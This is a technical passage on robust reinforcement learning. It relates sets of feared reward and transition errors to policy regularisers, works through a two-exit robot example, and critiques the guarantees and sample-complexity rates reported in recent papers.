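Husain and colleagues use occupancy penalties to extend the adversarial interpretation to problems that have no reward function. In imitation learning, the agent tries to match an expert's occupancy measure, and the adversary chooses a reward. The KL version penalises the adversary by the average of exp(−r') over the expert's state-action pairs, so assigning low rewards to those pairs increases the penalty. They also show that penalising the sum of the squared entries of μ gives a dual problem containing the square of the Bellman error, which is the gap between Q and its one-step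 update. Deep Q-learning minimises an error of this kind.

For other alpha-divergences, Brekelmans and colleagues find that the penalty on the adversary is no longer zero at the worst case, and they warn that the original reward may fall outside the robust set. The problem arises because the conjugate allows unnormalised occupancies. If the soft value of the perturbation is instead defined as a maximum over normalised occupancies and required to be at most zero, the set contains the original reward for every α and does not depend on the policy.

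## Starting from the feared reward errors and deriving the regulariser

Designers rarely think about reward errors in terms of α and β. They are more likely to have a rival reward function in mind, or an error bar on each reward, and to want a penalty that protects against exactly those errors. The duality also works in this direction. Let F be the feasible set that the designer has chosen. In a single decision, the most that a perturbation in F can take from a policy π is

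σ_F(π) = max over Δr in F of Σ_a π(a)Δr(a).

This is the support function of F. The worst-case expected reward is the ordinary expected reward minus σ_F(π), so σ_F is the regulariser. It is also the convex conjugate of the function that is zero inside F and infinite outside it. σ_F is convex in π even if F is not convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions.

Suppose the designer believes the robot's exits are worth (1.1, 0.8) but suspects they may be worth (0.7, 1.0). F then contains two perturbations, (0, 0) and (0.4, −0.2). If the robot goes left with probability p, the second perturbation reduces its expected reward by 0.4p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.2, so the penalty is max(0, 0.6p − 0.2). The penalty is zero up to p = 1/3 and then rises twice as fast as the unpenalised expected reward, 0.8 + 0.3p. The best policy therefore goes left with probability 1/3 and guarantees an expected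 reward of 0.9, which matches the direct solution of the game.

### Balls and intervals

A designer may know only the overall size of the errors, for example that their squares add up to at most ρ². F is then a ball of radius ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no perturbation in the ball lowers the agent's expected reward by more than ρ‖π‖₂, where ‖π‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared probabilities. The perturbation Δr(a) = ρπ(a)/‖π‖₂ lowers it by exactly that much, so the penalty is ρ‖π‖₂.

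The penalty depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. A ball in any norm gives a penalty in the dual norm, which is the largest value of Σ_a π(a)Δr(a) over perturbations of size one. The table shows the robot's best policy for three balls with ρ = 0.5.

| Limit on the errors | Penalty | Probability of going left | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error at most ρ | ρ | 1 | 0.600 |
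| Squared errors sum to at most ρ² | ρ‖π‖₂ | 0.734 | 0.630 |
| Absolute errors sum to at most ρ | ρ max_a π(a) | 0.5 | 0.700 |

If every reward can be wrong by the full ρ, the robot loses ρ whatever it does, so the penalty is a constant and doesn't change its behaviour. Randomising helps only when the adversary has to divide a limited budget between the actions. Even then, the robot always goes left if ρ is below 0.3, the difference in reward between the two exits.

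These balls include errors that a KL penalty excludes for lowering the average reward under π0. For the squared limit, the worst-case perturbation is (0.470, 0.170), which cuts both rewards and makes each exit worth 0.630. The ball also contains (0.4, 0), which represents an overestimate of the left exit alone.

The designer may instead bound the error separately for each action, so that Δr(a) is at most u(a). The adversary then sets each Δr(a) to u(a), and the penalty is Σ_a π(a)u(a). This penalty is linear in the policy, so the agent is in effect planning with the lowered reward r − u and has no reason to randomise. If the left exit may be overrated by 0.4 and the right exit by 0.05, their lowered rewards are 0.7 and 0.75, and the robot always goes right.

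### The equivalence theorem

Derman and colleagues proved in 2021 that this construction extends to sequences of decisions when the transitions are known and each state s has its own feasible set F_s. A policy's worst-case value then satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(a,s) − σ_{F_s}(π(·|s)), with Q(a,s) = r(a,s) + γE[V(s')].

The proof starts by writing the worst-case value as the largest V that satisfies V(s) ≤ Σ_a π(a|s)[Q(a,s) − Δr(a,s)] for every perturbation in F_s. The inequality holds for every perturbation exactly when it holds for the most harmful one, which subtracts σ_{F_s} from the expected Q-value. This removes the minimisation over rewards, and policy iteration converges at the same rate as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

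The equivalence also yields a rule for learning by gradient steps, which appears in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, the longer 2023 version of the paper. For the ball with squared errors, the rule weights each change in log π(a|s) by

Q(a,s) − ρπ(a|s)/‖π(·|s)‖₂,

which is the action value minus the worst-case perturbation. The agent can estimate this from experience in the nominal environment, the one that the designer's model describes. Some earlier robust methods instead sampled from every model in the uncertainty set, which therefore had to be finite.

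### Intervals that move with the policy

Fixed intervals give a linear penalty, so they cannot produce KL or Tsallis regularisation. Derman and her co-authors recover these penalties by letting the intervals depend on the policy. In the notation used here, the interval for a KL penalty is

Δr(a) ≤ (1/β) log( π(a)/π0(a) ) for every action a.

The adversary again takes the upper end of each interval, and these ends average to (1/β) KL(π‖π0) under π. For the Tsallis penalty ½(Σ_a π(a)² − 1), the interval is Δr(a) ≤ −(1 − π(a))/2.

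This restates the penalty more than it explains it. Any penalty of the form Σ_a π(a)f(a), convex or not, can be derived from intervals that end at f(a). The intervals also change whenever the policy does, so they do not describe a single set of rewards against which the designer can compare policies.

Brekelmans and colleagues compare these intervals with their own set for KL, which limits the average of exp(βΔr) under π0 to at most one. For the robot with β = 1, both modified rewards must be at least 0.961 to satisfy the intervals. On a plot of the two rewards, this is a quadrant with its corner at (0.961, 0.961). The KL set contains the whole quadrant, and its curved boundary passes through the corner, so both sets have the same worst case. The original reward (1.1, 0.8) is only in the KL set, because 0.8 is below 0.961. The intervals exclude the original reward whenever the policy differs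 from π0, since some action must then have π(a) < π0(a).

Each policy has its own quadrant, and the union of these quadrants is exactly the curved set. Any perturbation in the curved set has an exponential average of at most one, so the numbers π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) sum to at most one. Some policy therefore gives every action a probability of at least π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)), and the perturbation lies in that policy's quadrant.

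Brekelmans and colleagues print the intervals as running upwards from their end point, but they must run downwards. Because r' = r − Δr, upward intervals would let the adversary cut rewards without limit. Derman and colleagues warn that the larger curved set may produce overly conservative policies when a solver is only approximate. This could happen if the solver returns a perturbation outside the set or a loose lower bound. Otherwise the larger set has no disadvantage, because no reward in it is worse for the policy than the shared worst case.

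For Tsallis entropy the agreement is weaker than *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* claims. With the bonus ½S_2 and β = 1, the robot's best policy is (0.65, 0.35). The ends of the intervals are then (−0.175, −0.325), while the worst case in the fixed set is (−0.1225, −0.4225). Both raise the expected reward by 0.2275, but only the fixed set's worst case makes the two exits equally good, at 1.2225 each. The corner of the quadrant also lies slightly outside the fixed set, so neither set contains the other.

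Different sets of reward perturbations can therefore give the same regulariser, even if each set has to stay the same for every policy. For example, keeping only the boundary of the curved KL set leaves every policy's worst case unchanged. The regulariser does determine the largest such set, which contains every perturbation that lowers no policy's expected reward by more than that policy's penalty. This is the set to use for judging whether a particular error is covered.

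The policy alone determines even less about the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine note that when episodes have a fixed length, multiplying every reward in the set by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best robust policy unchanged. The same policy is therefore optimal for each of the resulting sets, but not for their union.

### Uncertain transitions

If the designer is also unsure where actions lead, the penalty has to depend on the values of the states. An error in a transition probability does little harm if the possible next states are equally good, and a lot if one of them is much worse. Derman and her co-authors derive a second support function for these errors. With a ball of radius ρ_r for the rewards and ρ_P for the transitions, the total penalty in a state is

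‖π(·|s)‖₂ ( ρ_r + γρ_P‖V‖₂ ),

where ‖V‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared values over all states. They call the result a twice regularised, or R², Markov decision process, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values.

This formula can be very pessimistic. Consider 100 states, each with a single action that earns 0.1 and leads to any of the states with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, every state is worth 10, and no valid change to the transition probabilities could alter that. Yet with ρ_P = 0.001 and no reward errors, the R² value is only 5.03. The ball includes errors that lower many transition probabilities without raising any others, so the probabilities no longer sum to one. The 2023 paper notes that Kumar and colleagues have since excluded such errors, which gives less conservative policies but takes more computation.

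The convergence proof also requires the radius ρ_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and no larger than a certain minimum over pairs of non-negative vectors of length one. The paper describes the meaning of this minimum as unclear, but it is the smallest transition probability from the state. If any transition is impossible, the condition therefore requires ρ_P = 0. This rules out most grid worlds, where an agent can reach only a few squares in one move. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithms still converged in the paper's grid worlds.

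### What the algorithms cost

R² methods are attractive in practice because they are fast. A standard robust algorithm solves an optimisation problem at every update, while an R² algorithm only has to compute a norm. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* gives these average times.

| Task | Standard | R² | Robust, with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy, 5 × 5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
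| Finding the best policy, 5 × 5 grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| One Q-learning update, 10 × 10 grid | 1.2 μs | 7.7 μs | 30,000 μs |
| One neural network update, Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

On the small grid, R² and robust evaluation produced the same values, and R² was 2,740 times faster. With the neural network, which estimates the norm of the values from a batch of stored experience, R² was about nine times faster. These ratios compare a formula with a numerical solver, so they apply only to sets whose support function has a formula.

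The learning algorithms also use a simpler set than the one behind the penalty above, with a separate ball for each state-action pair. Every update subtracts ρ_r + γρ_P‖V‖₂ from the target. The tests used the same radii for every pair, so this amount did not depend on the action. Once the values settle, the method is ordinary Q-learning with a constant subtracted from the reward at each step. This favours routes that end sooner, but it cannot make the agent prefer a safe action to a risky one if both take equally long.

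### Rectangularity

All these results for sequences assume that the adversary chooses the errors in each state independently of those in other states. The set of possible errors is then called rectangular, because it is a product of one set per state, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. If the errors are also independent across the actions within a state, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

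The assumption allows the calculation to be done one state at a time. Without it, finding the best robust policy can be NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. When only the reward is uncertain, the problem remains convex however the errors are linked, because the expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure μ(a,s).

Rectangularity is conservative because it lets the worst error occur in every state at once. Suppose the designer knows that the squared reward errors over all state-action pairs sum to at most 0.25. Any single error could then be as large as 0.5, so a rectangular set that covers every possibility needs a ball of radius 0.5 in each state. A deterministic agent that divides its time equally between 100 states would plan for an average loss of 0.5 per step. With a single ball over all the pairs, the penalty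 is

0.5‖μ‖₂ = 0.5 × √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.05,

a tenth as much. The adversary has to spread one budget over everything the agent does.

*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot et al., 2023) develops an approach that penalises the occupancy measure. The penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its visits widely, so its effect is similar to that of a state entropy bonus. With this penalty, the Bellman equation no longer holds state by state, because the harm from a reward error in one state depends on how much time the agent spends in the others.

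Reward errors can also be linked because a designer has given one feature of the reward, such as a robot's speed, a weight that is wrong by up to ρ. If g(a,s) is the feature's value, every possible error is a multiple of g, and the penalty is ρ|Σ_{a,s} μ(a,s)g(a,s)|. A rectangular set would instead let the error vary independently across states, so it could have different signs in different states.

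### The converse theorem

Some designers may hope to keep the familiar entropy bonus and adjust the reward instead of choosing a new penalty. A theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper seems to allow this. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularised policy is an optimal robust policy for the whole set.

The proof takes an optimal robust policy π* and defines the new reward as r(a,s) = log π*(a|s). With β = 1, the entropy objective in a single decision is −KL(π‖π*), which is largest at π = π*. For the robot with two candidate rewards, π* is (1/3, 2/3), so the new reward is (−1.099, −0.405). Entropy regularisation with this reward returns (1/3, 2/3).

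The theorem is correct, but building the reward requires already knowing the robust policy π*. The proof doesn't use the robustness of π*, so the same construction would work for the worst policy. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that one still needs robust optimisation to find what they call "this magical reward function", and suggest only that the computation might be amortised. The guarantee is also lost, since the entropy objective for the new reward is zero while the robot's true worst case is 0.9. If the best robust policy never takes some action, that action's new reward must be minus infinity.

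They also extend the claim to adversaries who choose the environment's dynamics. The argument replaces a random mixture of policies with one policy that depends only on the current state and visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture does. But these frequencies depend on the dynamics, so the replacement policy may too. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once and then goes either left twice or right twice. In a state reached after the first move, the replacement policy must go left half the time if both first moves lead there, but every time if only the left move does. The proof therefore works only when all the environments have the same dynamics.

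A more useful idea in the same appendix is to look for a reward r* whose entropy set contains all the candidate rewards r'. With β = 1, the condition is

Σ_a exp( r*(a,s) − r'(a,s) ) ≤ 1 for every state and every candidate r'.

The entropy objective for r* is then a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and one can search for the r* and policy that maximise it. For the robot, the best choice is r* = (−0.212, 0.486), which gives a lower bound of 0.890 and a 0.332 probability of going left. The actual worst case is therefore just under the optimal 0.9.

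Eysenbach and Levine tested this method on ten problems, each with five actions and five random reward functions. On average, it achieved 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 0.56 for a policy that treated each action's lowest reward as its true reward and 0.60 for choosing at random. The method gives up some reward because it protects against many more reward functions than the five candidates. With a short list of reward functions and known transitions, a linear programme finds the exact answer, so the approximation is worthwhile only when the exact problem is too large to solve.

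### Matching the penalty to the error

The table gives the penalty for each kind of error. The last row adds to whichever reward penalty applies.

| What the designer knows about the errors | Penalty | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward may be wrong by up to ρ | ρ at every step | None if episodes have equal length |
| Each reward has its own error bar, u(a,s) | Σ_a π(a\|s)u(a,s) | Plans with r − u and need not randomise |
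| Squared errors in each state sum to at most ρ² | ρ‖π(·\|s)‖₂ | Randomises between actions of similar value |
| Absolute errors in each state sum to at most ρ | ρ max_a π(a\|s) | Relies less on any single action |
| The true reward is on a short list | Largest expected loss over the list | Balances the candidates |
| Cuts come with increases that keep the average reward under π0 from falling | KL or another alpha-divergence from π0, if the errors fit its set | Stays near π0 |
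| Squared errors over all states sum to at most ρ² | ρ‖μ‖₂ | Spreads its visits |
| One feature g has a weight that is wrong by up to ρ | ρ\|Σ_{a,s} μ(a,s)g(a,s)\| | Depends less on that feature |
| Transition probabilities are also uncertain | A further term that grows with the state values | Plans for a lower future value |

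## What the generalisation guarantee promises and what it leaves out

The guarantee is the same for each penalty. For every modified reward r' in the robust set, a policy's expected discounted reward under r' is at least the value of its regularised objective under the original reward r. Brekelmans and colleagues call this zero-shot generalisation because the agent gets no further training after the reward changes.

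The proof takes two lines. Let μ be the policy's occupancy measure, Ω(μ) the whole penalty with its weight included, and Δr = r − r' a perturbation in the feasible set. Then

⟨μ, r'⟩ = ⟨μ, r⟩ − ⟨μ, Δr⟩

≥ ⟨μ, r⟩ − Ω(μ) − Ω*(Δr) ≥ ⟨μ, r⟩ − Ω(μ).

The first inequality holds because the conjugate Ω*(Δr) is a supremum and so is at least ⟨μ, Δr⟩ − Ω(μ). The second holds because Ω*(Δr) is at most zero throughout the feasible set. Neither inequality requires an optimal policy or a convex penalty. Convexity matters only for the earlier result that no higher bound is possible.

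With estimated rewards (1.1, 0.8), a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the robot goes left with probability 0.574, and its regularised value is 0.961. If the exits are really worth (1.0, 0.95), the perturbation is (0.1, −0.15). Its exponential average is 0.983, so the true reward is in the set. The robot earns 0.979.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee puts a floor under the policy's own reward, but another policy may do much better. Rewards in the set can rise without limit. If the right exit is really worth 10.8, the robot earns 5.23, far above its floor of 0.961, but always going right would earn 10.8. The reference policy, which tosses a coin, would earn 5.95, so the guarantee does not ensure an improvement on the reference policy either.

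The reference policy also has a guaranteed minimum reward, because its average reward cannot fall. The coin-tossing robot is guaranteed 0.95. Training with the penalty raises this guarantee by only 0.011 at β = 1 and by 0.086 at β = 10.

The guarantee does not cover changes to the environment's dynamics. The proof compares two rewards under the same occupancy measure μ, which changes if actions lead to different states. Suppose the room behind the left exit is locked half the time, in which case the task ends early. Every reward is still as the designer wrote it, but going left is now worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. The robot earns 0.714, well below 0.961.

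The guarantee also applies only to the robot's average reward over its random choices. If the true rewards are (0.6, 1.85), just inside the set, the robot gets 1.13 on average, but on 57% of its visits it goes left and gets 0.6.

The most serious gap is that the derivation doesn't show that the true reward lies in the set. The designer's choice of β and π0 determines the set, but the errors in the reward may be unrelated to either. If both exits are really worth 0.9, neither estimate is off by more than 0.2. Yet the exponential average is 1.063, so the true reward is outside the set, and the robot earns only 0.900.

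### A bound for any true reward

The weaker bound used earlier for the perturbation (0.4, 0) applies to any true reward, in the set or not. It comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which states that for every policy π and every function f of the action,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(f)].

The inequality is useful only if the expectation on its right-hand side is finite. It holds because no policy's regularised payoff can exceed the soft value. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the soft-value formula as a lemma and builds its analysis on it.

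Now let r̂ be the estimated reward on which the agent trained and r_true the true one. Setting f = β(r̂ − r_true), dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r_true] ≥ E_π[r̂] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) − (1/β) log E_π0[exp(β(r̂ − r_true))].

The first two terms on the right are the regularised objective, and the last is the slack. The slack is positive outside the set and at most zero inside it, where it can improve on the original guarantee. For true rewards of (1.0, 0.95), the slack is −0.017, so the bound is 0.978, very close to the 0.979 the robot earns.

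For true rewards of (0.9, 0.9), the slack is 0.061 and the bound is 0.900, which the robot meets exactly. The inequality is exact when π is proportional to π0 exp(β(r̂ − r_true)). That condition holds here because both exits are equally good, so the whole difference between the two estimates is error, and the robot's policy is the same one that optimising for that error would produce.

In a sequence of decisions, each state s has its own slack c(s), and the bound falls by the expected discounted sum of c(s) over the states that the trained policy visits. With γ = 0.99, a slack of only 0.061 in every state lowers the bound by 6.1.

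One can instead treat a whole episode as a single action. If episodes have a fixed length and no discounting, the KL divergence between the two distributions over episodes is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, because the transition probabilities cancel. The slack then depends on the total error over an episode that follows π0. The slack is smaller than in the step-by-step calculation if errors tend to cancel within an episode, and larger if they accumulate.

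### Choosing β from the size of the errors

Suppose the errors r̂ − r_true average zero over actions drawn from π0, and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ. This means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

E_π0[exp(t(r̂ − r_true))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t.

With t = β, the slack is at most βσ²/2. The true reward can therefore fall short of the estimated reward by no more than

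(1/β) KL(π‖π0) + βσ²/2.

The first term shrinks as β grows and the second grows with it. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = √(2 KL(π‖π0)) / σ,

at which the two terms are equal and the total loss is σ√(2 KL(π‖π0)).

For a finished policy, β is only a number in the bound and can differ from the β used in training. Choosing a β for training is harder because the policy's divergence from π0 depends on β. The β that maximises the guaranteed reward must satisfy the formula for the policy it produces. For the robot with σ = 0.1, this happens at β ≈ 10, where the KL divergence is 0.502 and the loss is 0.100. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0.986, compared with an apparent reward of 1.086. With two equally likely reference actions, centred errors of this size allow true rewards of (1.0, 0.9), under which the robot earns 0.995.

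If σ is 0.15 or more, no positive β satisfies the formula, and the bound is highest for a robot that follows π0. This is reasonable, because errors of 0.15 in opposite directions could make the right exit as good as the left.

The guarantee also assumes that errors average zero. If r̂ is too high by m on average under π0, the loss increases by m for every policy, whatever the value of β.

### The connection with PAC-Bayes bounds

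Learning theorists use the same inequality to prove PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a predictor does on new data than on its training data. The learner fixes a prior distribution over predictors before seeing any data, chooses a posterior distribution afterwards, and predicts with a random draw from the posterior. If each loss is between 0 and 1 and there are N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

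true loss ≤ training loss + [KL(posterior‖prior) + log(1/δ)]/β + β/(8N).

The prior corresponds to the reference policy and the posterior to the trained policy. The last term is βσ²/2 with σ² = 1/(4N), the value that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average of N such losses. The new term, log(1/δ), appears because the data are random and an unlucky sample could make the exponential average unusually large.

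The bound holds for all posteriors at once. This is essential because an agent picks its policy using the estimated rewards, so it tends to favour actions whose rewards it has overestimated. An ordinary confidence interval for one fixed policy does not account for this selection.

The same argument applies to a reward estimated from data. Suppose r̂(a) is the average of N measurements of each action's reward, with sub-Gaussian noise of scale s. Then σ = s/√N, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy earns at least

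E_π[r̂] − [KL(π‖π0) + log(1/δ)]/β − βs²/(2N).

With s = 1 and N = 100, σ is again 0.1. For a confidence of 95%, log(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the smallest possible loss for the robot's β = 10 policy rises from 0.100 to 0.26. The increase is large only because the robot has two actions and a small KL divergence. For a policy with a divergence of 20, the same confidence level raises the loss by about 7%.

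The designer has to fix β and π0 without looking at the measurements. Trying several values of β afterwards requires a small correction to δ. The argument fails if π0 is fitted to the same measurements, because the exponential average is then taken over a distribution that depends on the errors.

### What one must know about the errors

The slack depends on how r̂ − r_true varies over actions drawn from π0. One way to estimate it is to draw actions from the reference policy, measure the true reward of each, and average exp(β(r̂ − r_true)). The sample has to be separate from the data used to fit r̂, since a fitted model looks more accurate on its training data. Independent measurement noise with mean zero makes the estimate conservative by raising the average's expected value.

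An agent's designer can do this before training, and the result covers every policy. After training, it is simpler to measure the true reward on the trained policy's own actions, if possible.

A few rare actions can dominate the exponential average. Suppose every action has a true reward of 0, and the estimated reward is also 0 except for one action, where it is 2. The reference policy takes this action one time in a million. At β = 10, the action adds exp(20)/1,000,000, or about 485, to the exponential average, and the slack is 0.62. A sample of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the estimated slack is zero. Yet the trained policy takes the overrated action 99.8% of the time.

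Sampling therefore has to be combined with an assumption about the tails. The easiest one to justify is that the errors are bounded. If they always lie in an interval of width w, Hoeffding's lemma gives σ = w/2, and sampling is needed only to check the mean. But if rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, the errors can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so σ = 1 and the loss σ√(2KL) reaches 1 at a divergence of only 0.5. Justifying a smaller σ requires knowing how the reward model fails. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the exponential average may be infinite for every β.

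### Fast rates on the regularised objective

So far the reward errors have been constant, but an agent that can keep collecting noisy observations of the true reward can reduce them. Recent statistical work is about how many observations the agent needs. Most of this work measures success by the regularised objective. The shortfall is the gap between the best regularised value and the one the agent achieves, and the regret is the sum of the shortfalls over all rounds of learning.

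Under a KL penalty, the shortfall scales roughly with the square of the reward error when errors are small. As in the earlier check for optimality, the shortfall in a single decision is (1/β) KL(π‖π*), where π* is the best regularised policy for the true reward. For small errors, this is approximately β/2 times the variance of r̂ − r_true under the policy. When the robot's true rewards are (1.0, 0.95), the shortfall is 0.0077. If both errors are halved, so that the true rewards are (1.05, 0.875), the shortfall drops to 0.0019, about a quarter as much. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N samples, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/N. Without regularisation, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only like 1/√N, because a small error can reverse the order of two actions and switch the whole policy.

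*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) claimed the first result of this kind for contextual bandits, problems in which the agent sees a context, makes one decision and receives a reward. The number of samples the agent needs to come within ε of the best regularised value is proportional to β/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claimed the first regret bounds that grow logarithmically with the number of rounds in the standard online setting, where the agent chooses its own actions while learning.

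Three recent papers show when the fast rate applies. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an online problem with n actions and T rounds. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a fixed dataset collected by the reference policy. Both assume rewards between 0 and 1 and sub-Gaussian noise. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies sequences of decisions, with a simulator that supplies N sampled transitions for every state-action pair. The table omits logarithmic factors except log²T. Liu writes β for the penalty weight, so the table entries convert it to this report's notation.

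| Setting | Measure | Strong regularisation | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online bandit (Ji and colleagues) | Regret over T rounds | βn log²T | √(nT) |
| Offline bandit (Ji and colleagues) | Shortfall with N samples | βSnC/N | √(SnC/N) |
| Sequential, with a simulator (Liu) | Shortfall with N samples per pair | βH³/N | √(H³/N) |

S is the number of contexts, H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, and C is the largest ratio π*(a|s)/π0(a|s), which measures how well the data cover the best regularised policy. Each paper also proves nearly matching lower bounds, though Liu's apply only when the target accuracy is tight enough. With weak regularisation, the rates no longer depend on β and are those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

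In Liu's setting, the rate changes from slow to fast at about N = β²H³ samples per pair. For a horizon of 40, this is 64,000 samples at β = 1 and 6.4 million at β = 10. Liu simulated a small problem with this horizon, in which two actions lead to states that the agent keeps revisiting, and the average shortfall changed rate as predicted. The factor H³ comes from these repeated visits, which make an error about one state count many times. When Liu unrolled the loops into chains of new states, the growth was close to H².

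Liu assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly and is uncertain only about the transitions. The result therefore concerns how much data planning requires and does not directly apply to mistakes in the reward function.

### Exploration, pessimism and misspecified rewards

A KL penalty can replace some of the machinery that learning algorithms normally need. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regularised policy takes each action with probability at least π0(a) exp(−β), whatever the current estimates, so it never stops exploring. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove that an agent can therefore simply follow the regularised policy for its latest reward estimate, with no bonus for uncertain actions. The regret is at most of order

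β exp(2β) log T log(MT/δ),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and one of them must be the true one. The result extends to feedback in the form of comparisons between two actions. The factor exp(2β) is 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 10, so Wang and colleagues recommend greedy sampling for strong regularisation and find sharper bounds for explicit exploration when regularisation is weak.

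With a fixed dataset, the corresponding safeguard is pessimism, which lowers each estimate by an amount that is larger when less data supports it. The offline algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse subtracts this amount from every reward before applying the KL penalty. In the terms of the previous section, it protects against errors within an error bar on each reward as well as the errors in the KL set.

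Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, compare learning with and without pessimism over episodes of H steps. Without pessimism, the number of samples they prove sufficient grows as 1/ε but includes a factor of exp(βH(H + 1)), which is exp(110) for ten steps and β = 1. Pessimism removes the exponential factor and keeps the 1/ε rate. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm without pessimism may need fewer samples in practice, but they don't justify relying on the KL penalty alone when episodes are long.

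All these results assume that the agent can eventually learn the true reward function. Hong and colleagues drop this assumption for contextual bandits. They allow every candidate reward function to be wrong, as long as the best one is within ζ of the true reward for every context and action. The regret then has an additional term proportional to βζ²T. More data cannot remove this term, but a stronger penalty (smaller β) reduces it. For ζ = 0.1, the factor βζ² is 0.1 per round at β = 10 and 0.01 at β = 1.

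The limit ζ must hold even for actions that π0 almost never takes, which is stricter than requiring a small exponential average. The algorithm also requires the value of ζ in advance, although Hong and colleagues describe a standard way to search over candidate values. They leave heavy-tailed errors to future work.

### Regret on the true reward

A policy can have low regret on the regularised objective and high regret on the reward itself. Suppose the robot is given the exact values of the exits, (1.1, 0.8), and uses the best regularised policy for β = 1. Its regularised regret is zero, but it earns 0.972 per visit on average instead of 1.1, so after 1,000 visits it has lost about 128 compared with always going left. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have the best ordinary regret.

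Strong regularisation also makes the regularised target easier to reach. Liu proves that the reference policy, which uses no data, falls short of the best regularised value by at most βH³/8 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a single decision at β = 1, the coin-tossing robot falls short by 0.011 on the regularised objective and 0.15 on the reward. Comparing rates at two values of β can therefore mislead, because the agent is solving a different problem at each.

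The same distinction arises in imitation learning, where the agent has demonstrations from an expert but no reward. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which an adversary searches for a reward function that separates the agent from the expert, with a KL penalty on the policy and a squared penalty on the reward. With N expert demonstrations and K episodes of practice, the error, measured as a gap in the regularised game, is of order 1/N + 1/K, even for experts who act randomly. The general methods in the paper's comparison need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to reduce the ordinary difference in performance between agent and expert to ε when the expert may act randomly.

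Someone who cares only about the true reward could use a very weak penalty, so that the regularised and unregularised objectives nearly agree. Liu notes that with a uniform reference policy over n actions, the best regularised value is within (H log n)/β of the best unregularised one. Reducing this difference to ε requires β to be about (H log n)/ε. With a penalty this weak, the fast rate no longer applies, and the agent again needs a number of samples proportional to H³/ε² for each state-action pair.

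## Testing trained agents under changed rewards and dynamics

The guarantee is that the agent earns at least its regularised value under every reward function in the robust set. One can check this on a trained agent, but because the guarantee is a theorem, a failed check would indicate a mistake in the code or in the estimated value. Experiments are more useful for testing whether regularised agents also cope with changes not chosen to fit the set, such as a moved goal or a wall across the usual route.

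### What a sound test needs

A tester can compute the worst-case perturbation directly from the trained policy's probabilities, as (1/β) log(π/π0) for a KL penalty. But scoring each agent on its own worst case only gives its regularised objective, which the regularised agent was trained to maximise. To avoid this, the tester should fix a list of altered rewards in advance, with some perturbations inside the feasible set and some outside it, and test every agent on the same list.

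The choice of comparison agents matters as much. An unregularised agent shows how much reward is lost to the penalty when nothing changes, and agents trained at several values of β show whether protection grows with the penalty. An agent trained against an explicit adversary shows whether a purpose-built method does better. The test should also include the reference policy, since it has its own guarantee. The table gives an example of such a test for the robot at the junction, whose exits are worth 1.1 and 0.8.

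| Policy | No change | Δr = (0.5, −1.046), in the β = 1 set | Δr = (0.4, 0), outside the set | Worst case over the β = 1 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.100 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.407 |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 1.086 | 0.659 | 0.705 | 0.583 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.972 | 1.130 | 0.743 | 0.961 |
| Fair coin | 0.950 | 1.223 | 0.750 | 0.950 |

The β = 1 policy has a worst case of 0.961, against 0.407 for the robot that always goes left. Almost all of this advantage comes from randomising, because choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees 0.950. An experiment that compares a random policy only with a deterministic one therefore cannot show that the penalty produced the right amount of randomness.

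### Why random noise is a weak test

Adding random noise to the rewards is easier than searching for a harmful change, but it tests average performance rather than the worst case. Suppose the tester tosses a coin for each exit and raises or lowers its reward by 0.2. The noise averages zero, so neither policy's average reward changes. The unregularised robot, which always goes left, still earns more than the β = 1 policy (1.1 against 0.972).

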